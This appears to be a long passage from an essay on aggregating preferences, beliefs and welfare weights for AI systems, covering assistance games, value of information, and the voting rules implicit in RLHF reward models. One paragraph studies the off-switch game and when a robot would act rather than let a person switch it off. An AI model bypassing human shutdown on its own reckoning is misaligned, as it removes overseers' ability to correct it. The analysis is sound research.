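The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows what can go wrong when people disagree. Two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both want to fight.

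Under the unanimity condition, society should prefer the duel too. But the gentlemen want opposite outcomes and agree only because they also hold opposite beliefs, which can't both be right. If each had an even chance, the duel would be worth −2 to both of them. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the agreement is not a good reason for society to support the duel, but they don't conclude that society must stop it.

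Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a small traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love it and expect the bridge to bring a few conveniences without disturbing it. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

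He had proved in 1995 that unanimity can also require a group to hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose Chloe thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and Ana thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. The group can promise Ana a small treat either if it rains or if it stays dry. Ana prefers the promise that pays out in dry weather and Chloe doesn't care which Ana gets, so the group must prefer it too. A group that maximises expected utility can do so only if it thinks dry weather is more likely. If the treat is for Chloe instead, the same reasoning requires the group to think rain is more likely.

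The group can't believe both, so no group ranking meets all the conditions. If we apply unanimity only when every person has a strict preference, Mongin's theorem allows a group ranking, but only one that takes either its probabilities or its utilities from a single person.

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem by applying unanimity only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone accepts. They prove that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of individual probabilities, though they need further conditions to rule out negative weights. The two sets of weights can differ, so a meteorologist could count for more when the system estimates the chance of rain without counting for more when it sets the temperature.

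Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test, in which unanimity counts only if some single belief, if shared by everyone, would make the choice good for all of them. A trade between someone who likes apples and someone who likes pears can pass this test, but the duel fails because no single belief gives both men more than a five in six chance of winning.

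Averaging people's beliefs can produce a badly wrong estimate when they have different evidence. Mongin describes an urn in which only a few of the balls, say 10 per cent, are white. Ana and Chloe each draw a ball in private and put it back. They then estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each has drawn a white ball, so each thinks the total is even only if the other has also drawn one, and puts the chance at 10 per cent. The average is also 10 per cent. But anyone who knows how they reached their estimates can infer that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

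*Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective* argues that even the restricted form of unanimity can lead a group to a choice that everyone would reject if they pooled what they knew. It also argues that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information. An AI system could often pool their information by asking people why they believe something as well as how strongly.

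### Weights that follow the better predictor

People who trust their own forecasts may not want a shared machine to average those forecasts with everyone else's. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what plan such people would choose for the machine. A plan specifies in advance what the machine will do after anything it might observe. They look for Pareto-optimal plans, meaning that no change would make one person better off, judged by that person's own beliefs, without making someone else worse off by theirs.

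In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If they split it equally, each gets a value of 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

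A machine can carry out that plan only if its weights depend on the colour. With fixed weights, it makes the same choice whatever the colour. It gives Alice the whole cake if she has more than two thirds of the total weight, gives it all to Bob if she has less than one third, and cuts it in half if her share is in between.

1. The machine can choose between plans at random, so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. It follows that a Pareto-optimal plan maximises w_A × E_A(U_A) + w_B × E_B(U_B) for some starting weights w_A and w_B. Here E_A is an expectation based on Alice's beliefs, and E_B is one based on Bob's.
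2. Alice's expected utility is the sum, over everything the machine might observe, of P_A(o) × E_A(U_A given o). P_A(o) is the probability she gives to observation o. Bob's has the same form.
3. The plan can specify a different action for each observation. After observing o, the machine should therefore maximise w_A × P_A(o) × E_A(U_A given o) + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B(U_B given o).

The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake is red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores 10. If they had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and the machine would have kept to Harsanyi's fixed proportions.

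The same thing can happen in the shared house. Suppose Chloe starts with a weight of 2, so the system would keep the house mild. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, while Ana and Ben think there is a 30 per cent chance. Rain doesn't affect how any of them feels about the temperature. If it rains, Chloe's weight relative to the others becomes 2 × 0.7/0.3, or about 4.7, and the system cools the house. If it stays dry, her weight falls to about 0.86 and the system warms it. Before they see the weather, all three prefer this plan to a mild house, because each expects a utility of 0.7 from it, while a mild house would give Ana and Ben 0.6 and Chloe 0.5.

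### Whether a public machine should settle bets

Critch and Russell suggest that families, office teams or companies may be more willing to share an AI system if it takes their different beliefs into account. Two countries might agree to own a powerful AI jointly instead of racing to build their own. If each country expects its own predictions to be more accurate, both will prefer a plan that shifts weight to the better predictor over any fixed split.

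The housemates' agreement is nevertheless spurious in Mongin's sense. If the true chance of rain is 50 per cent, the plan gives everyone an expected utility of 0.5, so Ana and Ben do worse than they would in a mild house and Chloe does no better. The plan also fails the no-betting test, because Chloe gains only if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, and Ana and Ben gain only if it is below 40 per cent.

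For a machine that serves the public, the more serious problem is that this plan gives less weight to people's interests when their forecasts are wrong, though it makes sense to trust their next forecasts less. The changes in weight also multiply. If Chloe and the others disagree in the same way about five separate days and she is right each time, her relative weight rises about 69-fold. People with poor schooling or little access to reliable news would probably lose influence over decisions about their own lives, and young children couldn't make forecasts at all.

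Critch and Russell also assume that everyone knows what the others believe and still disagrees, which they recognise is a critical assumption. It may be realistic for two governments after long negotiations, but millions of strangers would not know one another's beliefs, and many might change their minds if they did. People may also stop supporting the plan once they have lost. Bob likes the plan before he sees the cake, but when the cake turns out to be red, he has good reason to ask for half.

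A public system could instead use the best available forecasts for everyone and keep the weights fixed. Ana and Chloe could still bet on rain with their own money. In the comments, the CEV essay's author makes the related suggestion that an AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone else, and that unanimity could apply to what people would want if they knew those probabilities. As with Harsanyi's true preferences, whoever controls the forecasts could use them to overrule people. This is a reason to publish the forecasts and let people challenge them, but the risk seems smaller than that of letting the weather determine whose comfort matters.

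## Acting while preferences and weights are uncertain

A heating system has to choose a temperature while uncertain about what people want and how much each of them has at stake. It can't check these estimates the way it can check a rain forecast against the next day's weather. AI researchers have a fairly good account of how to act under this uncertainty when the system serves one person. When it serves several, the same approach can lead to different temperatures depending on whose utility is used as the unit of measurement.

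### Paperclips and staples

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the assistance game. The human and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. Sharing a reward doesn't mean sharing tastes, so a robot that sees the human make coffee every morning should learn to get her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

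In an example from Russell's 2019 slides, Harriet values a paperclip at θ dollars and a staple at 1 − θ dollars. Her θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, but Robbie considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet makes two items while Robbie watches. Robbie then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

| Harriet makes | Value | Robbie then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
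| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | **$51.00** |
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |

If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples. But if Robbie watches her do this and assumes she is acting as if alone, he learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average value of θ is then 0.25, so 90 staples seem to be worth $67.50 to her, and he makes them. By making one of each instead, she gives up two cents but ends up $4.08 better off. Robbie can interpret this choice correctly because anyone with a strong preference would have made two of the same thing. In the best pair of strategies, Harriet makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

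Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds about 27 cents to a total of $69, which is less than this case suggests, because most values are too far from a half for the signal to matter. The solution also assumes that the two players coordinate perfectly in advance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the human's best strategy depends on both what the human wants and what the robot currently believes, and people in a real house will often misjudge what the robot believes.

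A robot that is uncertain about human preferences can still be useful. In Russell's example, Harriet asks her robot, Robbie, for coffee, and Robbie learns that she values coffee more than he had assumed. Robbie doesn't need to know how she values everything else as long as he leaves it unchanged. Russell thinks leaving things unchanged is usually safe because people acting on their preferences have already shaped the world around them.

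Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose Robbie has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −0.6 to Harriet. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching himself off is worth 0. If he waits for her decision, she allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 on average. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot might not wait. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn what people want. The second reason matters if Harriet makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.8e, so Robbie does better to act at once if e is above 0.375.

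### When a question is worth its cost

A robot can also ask questions before acting, and *Value of Information* (2026) describes how an AI agent can decide whether to ask. For each question, the agent estimates the utility it could achieve after hearing the answer, then subtracts the utility of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

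Suppose Ana is alone in the house and the system thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she has a fever. Her utilities for warm, mild and cool are 1, 0.6 and 0 if she is well, and 0, 0.5 and 1 if she has a fever. The expected utilities are 0.7, 0.57 and 0.3, so the system would choose warm if it didn't ask. If it asks and Ana answers correctly, it can always choose the option with utility 1. The question is worth asking if being asked lowers her utility by less than 0.3.

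The system could also warm the house and let Ana correct it. If a question and a correction each reduce her utility by 0.1, asking gives 0.9. Acting first gives an expected utility of almost 0.97 if she can correct a mistake quickly, because she has to correct the system only 30 per cent of the time.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that makes this comparison. A language model lists what the user might mean, estimates how well each possibility fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers and corrections. On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than a system that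 always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer.

The users in these tests were language models that had been told what to want, and real people may find questions harder to answer. In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 267 people each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of their later choices, one given only the instructions predicted 71 per cent, and one given no information about the person predicted 65 per cent. An agent given just two well-chosen examples was as accurate as one given the written instructions.

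People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56 per cent had picked the better one, which is not reliably different from guessing. An assistant should therefore be cautious about relying on people's opinions of how best to learn their preferences. It also has to limit its questions, since several tasks may compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that an agent can search for missing information itself to keep the person free to help with other tasks.

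### A weight that is either 1 or 3

The fever calculation assumed that temperature matters as much to Ana when she is ill as when she is well. If it matters three times as much when she is ill, the expected utilities become 0.7, 0.87 and 0.9, and the system should cool the house. Ana could settle this by saying, before she knows whether she will be ill, which gambles she would accept.

That doesn't work if she is unsure of her own preferences. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* quotes an example by Alex Mennen. Someone prefers C to B and B to A, and thinks the gain from A to C is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times the gain from A to B. She can choose B for certain or a gamble that gives her a 20 per cent chance of C and otherwise A. If she sets the gain from A to B at 1, the gamble has an expected value of 1.2 and B has a value of 1. If she sets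 the gain from A to C at 1, the gamble has an expected value of 0.2 and B has an expected value of 0.3. Her choice therefore depends on which gain she uses as the unit.

The same problem arises when a system serves several people. In the version of the assistance game that Fickinger and colleagues study, the robot maximises the sum of the humans' payoffs, so the payoffs must be on one scale. Suppose the heating system has each person's utilities on that person's own scale but assigns equal probability to w being 1 or 3. It can measure everything in Ana's units, multiplying Chloe's utilities by 1 or 3, or in Chloe's units, multiplying Ana's and Ben's by 1 or 1/3.

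| | Warm | Mild | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if w = 1, in either unit | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Total if w = 3, in Ana's units | 2 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Total if w = 3, in Chloe's units | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Average in Ana's units** | 2 | **2.2** | 2 |
| **Average in Chloe's units** | **1.33** | 1.3 | 1 |

With the same beliefs, the system chooses mild when it measures totals in Ana's units and warm when it measures them in Chloe's, and it would choose cool with another choice of unit. If w is 3, converting from Ana's units to Chloe's divides every total by 3. The best temperature in that case stays the same, but the case counts a third as much in the average. The system therefore acts as if w were 2 when it uses Ana's units and 1.5 when it uses Chloe's.

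Reducing Suffering describes the same problem for animals. We can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and we think it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human or only a quarter as much. If we fix the value of a human at 1, helping the elephants is worth 1.25 on average, so we should help them. If we instead fix the value of two elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 1.25 on average, so we should help the human. The essay argues that this is another form of the problem of interpersonal comparison.

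Averaging works if the uncertainty is only about facts and we have already chosen what to measure. Suppose the housemates agree to measure their stakes in lost sleep. The system knows that Ana and Ben each lose 10 minutes at their worst temperature and thinks Chloe loses either 10 or 30 at hers. Compared with everyone having their worst temperature, the average total sleep saved is 20 minutes for warm, 22 for mild and 20 for cool, so the system chooses mild. Now suppose it knows that Chloe loses 30 minutes and is unsure whether Ana and Ben each lose 30 or 10. The averages become 40, 39 and 30, so it chooses warm. In both versions w is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so the system needs to know whose stakes are uncertain as well as the probabilities of w.

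If the builder can't decide whether lost sleep or people's own ratings are the right measure, they have no such common unit. More sleep data would not help the builder work out how many minutes of lost sleep are worth one point on a satisfaction scale.

### Choosing the unit first

The simplest response is to choose a unit before averaging. Pearce's observer, who sees only rankings, can average over everything she doesn't know because she has already put every possibility on one scale. Builders could do the same by scoring the best available total 1 and the worst 0 under each value of w. If w is 1, warm, mild and cool then score 1, 0.7 and 0. If w is 3, they score 0, 0.7 and 1. Mild has the highest average, at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the other two.

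Reducing Suffering applies this rule to the elephants and gets a tie. It also describes a case where the rule gives a bad answer. Someone unsure whether only her own welfare matters or all animals' welfare does would probably have to act selfishly, because she can move her own welfare much closer to its maximum than she can move everyone's. Like the range scaling it copies, the rule also gives answers that depend on which options are listed.

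We might instead use the unit we understand best. People know human pain from experience and elephant pain only by comparison with it, which is a reason to measure both in human terms. But this doesn't help the housemates much, since Ana and Chloe each know their own discomfort best.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) characterises when a group's utilities can be measured in a common unit, as a benchmark for when a planner may place differences in utility on a single scale. Choice data alone can't determine that scale, as tripling Chloe's utilities showed, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) leaves the choice of scale to the planner's discretion.

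Choosing a unit lets the system rank every option, but the choice is arbitrary and may determine the result. Builders who do this should at least publish the unit and check whether another reasonable one would change the system's decision.

Reducing Suffering favours avoiding a common unit by imagining a parliament whose factions bargain. In the house, one faction would believe that w is 1 and the other that w is 3. If each controlled the thermostat on half the days, the house would alternate between warm and cool. The first faction would score this at an average total of 1.5 and a mild house at 1.7, while the second would score them at 2.5 and 2.7. Both would therefore agree to keep the house mild, without either adopting the other's unit. The agreement depends on how much control each faction starts with. If the first had 90 per cent of the days, it would expect 1.9 from alternating and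 would refuse the mild house.

### Rankings that hold at every plausible weight

Sen suggested in 1970 that a group could give each person's welfare a weight known only to lie within some range, and rank one option above another only if every weight in the range gave that result. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains that this method ranks more pairs of options than unanimity does, but fewer than a sum with exact weights. For example, it ranks Rome without the fire above Rome with it, even though Nero enjoyed the fire, because his enjoyment could outweigh everyone else's losses only if his weight were enormous.

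In the shared house, warm beats mild when w is below 1.6, warm beats cool when w is below 2, and mild beats cool when w is below 2.4.

| What the builder believes about w | Rankings that always hold | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1.5 | warm over mild over cool | warm |
| Between 1 and 2.2 | mild over cool | warm, mild |
| Between 1.8 and 2.2 | mild over warm, mild over cool | mild |
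| Between 1.8 and 3 | mild over warm | mild, cool |
| Between 1 and 3 | none | all three |

The choice of unit doesn't matter here, because the method never adds totals from different values of w. Pivato thinks rough comparisons can settle some decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. But the builder still has to choose the range of w, and raising its upper end from 1.5 to 2.2 replaces a definite answer with a choice between two options.

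When the method leaves several options, somebody has to decide what to do. If the system leaves the thermostat alone, this favours whoever set it last. Russell's reason for leaving things unchanged is weaker here, because the current temperature may reflect only Chloe's preferences.

Letting the system choose freely among unranked options can also leave the house worse off. Suppose w is between 1 and 2.2. The method doesn't rank mild against warm, or warm against cool, so the system may switch from mild to warm and then from warm to cool. But cool is worse than mild whatever the true weight. To prevent such a sequence, the system has to remember which options it has already passed up.

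Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, offers two interpretations of the gaps in such a ranking. There may be a true comparison that we don't know, or there may be no fact to know. Research could narrow the range in the first case, but in the second, no amount of data would let the system determine whether warm or mild is better.

### Keeping the largest regret small

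Another method, the minimax-regret rule, doesn't require probabilities for w and gives an answer unless actions tie. It picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines an action's regret as how far it falls short of the best that was possible, given what turns out to be true.

If w is 1, the best total is 2, so warm has a regret of 0, mild 0.3 and cool 1. If w is 3, the best total in Ana's units is 3, so warm has a regret of 1, mild 0.3 and cool 0. The largest regret is 1 for warm, 0.3 for mild and 1 for cool, so the system chooses mild. This protects it from a large mistake in either case, even though mild isn't the best choice in either.

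People sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which here means picking the option with the highest total for the group in its worst case. The maximin rule discussed earlier instead compared options by the outcome for the worst-off person.

| Rule | In Ana's units | In Chloe's units |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | mild | warm |
| Maximin over values of w | warm | cool |
| Minimax regret | mild | mild |

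Of these rules, only minimax regret gives the same answer in both units here, and that is partly luck. If w were instead either 1 or 2.5, the rule would pick mild in Ana's units, where mild's largest regret is 0.3 and warm's is 0.5. In Chloe's units it would pick warm, because warm's largest regret falls to 0.2. So a builder who uses this rule still needs a common unit.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) assumes that everyone's utilities are comparable and lie between 0 and 1. A planner knows how well off people are under the present policy and what share of them would vote for a new one, but not how much each person would gain or lose. Manski shows that minimax regret favours the new policy if its share of the vote is larger than the average utility under the present policy.

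Suppose everyone has a utility of 0.7 now, and 60 per cent vote for a change. The supporters' utility could rise to at most 1, and the opponents' could fall to 0, so average utility after the change would be between 0.42 and 0.88. The largest possible regret is 0.18 from keeping the present policy and 0.28 from changing it, so the planner keeps the policy despite the majority. If everyone starts at 0.3, a 40 per cent vote is enough to justify the change, because people have more to gain and less to lose. A planner using maximin would never make the change in either case, since the new policy could always turn out worse.

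Minimax regret also ignores how likely each possibility is. In the house, it would choose the mild setting even if there were a 99 per cent chance that w is 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a small regret doesn't show that we have learned the weights accurately, and that a limit on regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. For example, if the mild setting broke, the system could no longer keep its regret, in Ana's units, below 1.

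### Waiting and asking

A system that doesn't know w could try to find out before acting. If it learned whether w is 1 or 3, it could choose warm in the first case and cool in the second. This would raise the expected total from 2.2 to 2.5 in Ana's units, a gain of 0.3, and from 1.33 to 1.5 in Chloe's units, a gain of about 0.17. Even the decision to ask can therefore depend on the unit. If asking lowers Ana's welfare by 0.28 in her own units, it is still worthwhile in those units. In Chloe's units, the same loss averages about 0.19, which is more than the gain, so asking is not worthwhile.

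Asking several people is also harder than asking one. In the off-switch example, Robbie learns from Harriet's decision whether his plan is good for her. But if Ana switches off the cooling, that only confirms that she dislikes the cold. The system doesn't learn how much her discomfort should count against Chloe's. People may also exaggerate if they know the system gives more weight to strong feelings.

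The system can sometimes experiment instead. It could try each temperature for a week and record how everyone sleeps, which would help if the housemates have agreed that lost sleep is the right measure. Trials suit a thermostat because its setting is easy to change back, but they are less useful for irreversible actions, such as an AI agent buying a non-refundable ticket.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies an assistance game in which the robot can defer to the human instead of recommending an action. In the shared house, the system would have to defer to three people who disagree, so they would need a way to decide among themselves. Until they had one, the temperature would stay the same, and anyone who already liked it would have little reason to settle the matter quickly.

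## What training on human comparisons aggregates

Developers who use RLHF face the same uncertainty about weights, but few treat the weights as a choice. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons already combines their preferences by a definite rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find the same in learned auctions and ranking systems, where the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) acts as a voting rule whether or not anyone intended it.

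### The voting rule inside a reward model

We can write the usual formula for people's choices, called the Bradley–Terry model, as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising this loss:

L(r) = sum over all recorded choices of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

A choice adds little to the loss if the winner scores much higher than the loser, and a lot if the winner scores much lower.

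To isolate the voting rule, suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons, that every pair comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score at all. Let P(a, b) be the share of choices that favour a over b, counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of what happens:

1. If we raise r(a) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the sum, over every answer b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b). At the minimum this sum is zero.
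2. So for each answer a, the sum of P(a, b) equals the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)). The first sum is a's Borda score, its total share of wins against all the answers.
3. The second sum rises with r(a), and it is the same function of r(a) for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore always gets a higher reward.

Suppose the three housemates in the shared house always choose according to their rankings. Warm then wins two thirds of its comparisons with mild and with cool, and mild wins two thirds of its comparisons with cool. The fitted scores are about 0.47 for warm, 0 for mild and −0.47 for cool, which is the same order as their Borda points of 4, 3 and 2. Ernst Zermelo used the equation in step 2 to rank tournament players in 1929, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed out its consequence for RLHF in 2023.

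The loss has no term for who made a choice, so if Chloe supplies twice as many comparisons as Ana or Ben, her preferences get twice the weight.

The next stage of training can make the model almost always choose an answer that had only a modest lead. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger k. If the model starts by choosing each temperature a third of the time, k = 1 gives warm 50 per cent, mild 31 and cool 19. At k = 10, warm gets 99 per cent and the model almost never chooses cool, even though a third of the comparisons favoured cool over warm. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, gives the same result in this idealised setting.

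Some developers collect several people's labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The two rules give the same result in the original house, but not once the noisy fans are on the list. Mild then has the most Borda points, while warm comes first under Copeland because it wins all four of its majority contests. But the Copeland rule doesn't account for the size of a majority, so a 51 per cent preference counts as much as a unanimous one.

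### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda rule's weakness for near-copies matters more for language models than for elections, because a model asked the same question many times tends to produce paraphrases of a few answers. In the earlier cycle, warm beats mild, mild beats cool and cool beats warm, each by two to one. All three temperatures have an average win rate of 50 per cent, so the reward model scores them equally. If someone adds a second cool setting indistinguishable from the first, mild's average rises to 54 per cent, cool stays at 50 and warm falls to 46. Mild now comes first because it beats cool and that win counts twice. Copying warm instead would have made cool win, and copying mild would have made warm win.

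Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward fitting has this defect. They require that when an answer is added close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly equal scores and every other score barely changes. To achieve this, they weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer on the list, then multiply the loss for each comparison by both answers' weights.

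They illustrate the weights with a square whose points stand for possible answers. If the list contains three corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a point right beside the third corner lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third corner and its neighbour share the remaining 0.42. In the cycle, the two cool settings would share cool's weight, and the three temperatures would tie again.

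The guarantee assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-copies. The noisy fans violate this assumption because all three housemates always pick the quieter one. If the three mild settings split mild's weight equally, mild still ties with warm.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but when the researchers added near-copies to the data, it scored descriptions about art highest. The weighted version's scores hardly changed. The researchers designed the experiment to show the problem and say it does not indicate how often near-copies cause this problem in practice. Developers who use the weights also have to decide how to measure the distance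 between two answers and what counts as a possible answer.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every answer can have its own score, reward fitting respects unanimity, because the Borda rule does. Real reward models must score new answers, so they compute scores from an answer's features, using the same parameters for every answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a model can rank b above a even when everyone prefers a to b.

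Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example that needs only one rater. The model scores each answer on two features, using the formula θ₁ × (first feature) + θ₂ × (second feature). The rater's preferences follow the same formula, with θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1.

| Answer | Features | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
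| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | about −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the fitted model ranks B higher. Because θ₁² + θ₂² must equal 1, giving one feature more weight leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the other answers by a large amount, mainly in the first feature. Putting almost all the weight on that feature fits those two comparisons well, and the small difference between B and C hardly affects the loss.

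When several raters disagree about a comparison, minimising the loss keeps the scores small without an explicit budget, because a large gap between the two scores would fit some of their choices very badly. Ge and colleagues use three answers that a majority ranks in one order and everyone else ranks in reverse, and add a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers the copy of the third answer to the original, but the fitted model ranks the original higher. They prove that this can happen with Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide class of similar losses. In linear models like this one, rules that use only majority preferences can also overrule a unanimous preference.

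Thousands of raters rarely agree perfectly, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that perfect agreement is much more likely when the "voters" are a few written principles. For example, some developers train models on judgements of which answer is more helpful, more honest or less harmful. An answer that is better than another on all three counts could still get a lower reward.

A bigger model does not necessarily fix the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can persist with polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are bounded. However, they show that a linear model respects unanimity, under suitable further assumptions, if the comparisons in the data point equally often in every direction of the feature space and the two answers always differ by the same distance. Even then, the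 model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

Ge and colleagues instead propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that beats the most others by majority vote, chosen from those that a linear model could rank there without contradicting a preference all raters share. The rule works only if each rater's ranking fits some linear model.

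*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption. It adds a separate correction to each answer's linear score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. New answers have no correction, so developers can deploy only the linear part. A second version therefore penalises the linear part's own mistakes. On a dataset of people's judgements about deliberation, this version violated about 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary linear fitting did, a useful but modest improvement.

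Cycles are also a problem for a model with richer features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit. The paper's example is a cycle with two-thirds majorities, like the one in the house. A model that can't distinguish warm from cool must give them equal scores, although two thirds of people prefer cool. For a model that can distinguish all three temperatures to fit the majorities, each temperature would have to score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the next. Those gaps add up to 2.08 round the cycle, but the differences between any three scores add up to zero round a cycle.

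Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. A model with extra features can ignore them and give the same scores as before, so the features aren't harmful in themselves. In the cycle, the best model of either kind scores all three temperatures equally and has the same total loss. The medium-sized optimum probably depends more on how well training finds good scores than on any limit on what richer models can express.

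### How much welfare can be lost

A reward model can avoid all these faults and still choose an option with low total welfare, because the comparisons it is trained on don't record how much people gain or lose. Social choice theorists measure how much welfare a rule for choosing options can lose by its distortion. For each population, they divide the highest average utility any option could achieve by the average utility the rule achieves. The rule's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

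In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person chooses a over b with probability σ(η × (u(a) − u(b))), where σ is the logistic function, the person's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply choices reflect utility. At η = 4.6, someone comparing the best possible option with the worst picks the worst 1 per cent of the time. Choices between options of similar value are closer to evenly split, so how often a person chooses a over b gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Choices would contain no such information if people always chose the option they preferred.

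Pooling everyone's choices can hide how strongly each person prefers an option. Suppose people follow a logistic choice model with η = 5. Chloe gains 1 from a cool house rather than a warm one, while Ana and Ben each gain about 0.22 from a warm one. Chloe then picks cool 99.3 per cent of the time, and Ana and Ben each pick warm 74.7 per cent of the time. If all three make the same number of comparisons, warm and cool each win half of them, as they would if nobody cared about the temperature. But the total gain from cool is 1, and from warm only 0.43. Chloe has almost five times as much at stake as Ana, but the pooled choices understate this because she can't pick cool more than 100 per cent of the time.

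Gölz and colleagues extend this idea to a long list of options. A small minority values one option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that option at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount. With the right proportions, every pair of options splits people evenly, so the data don't show which option the minority values. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below η/(4σ(η) − 2), which is about η/2 when η is large. With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any method that rarely chooses an option that loses to all the others.

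### Choosing by lottery

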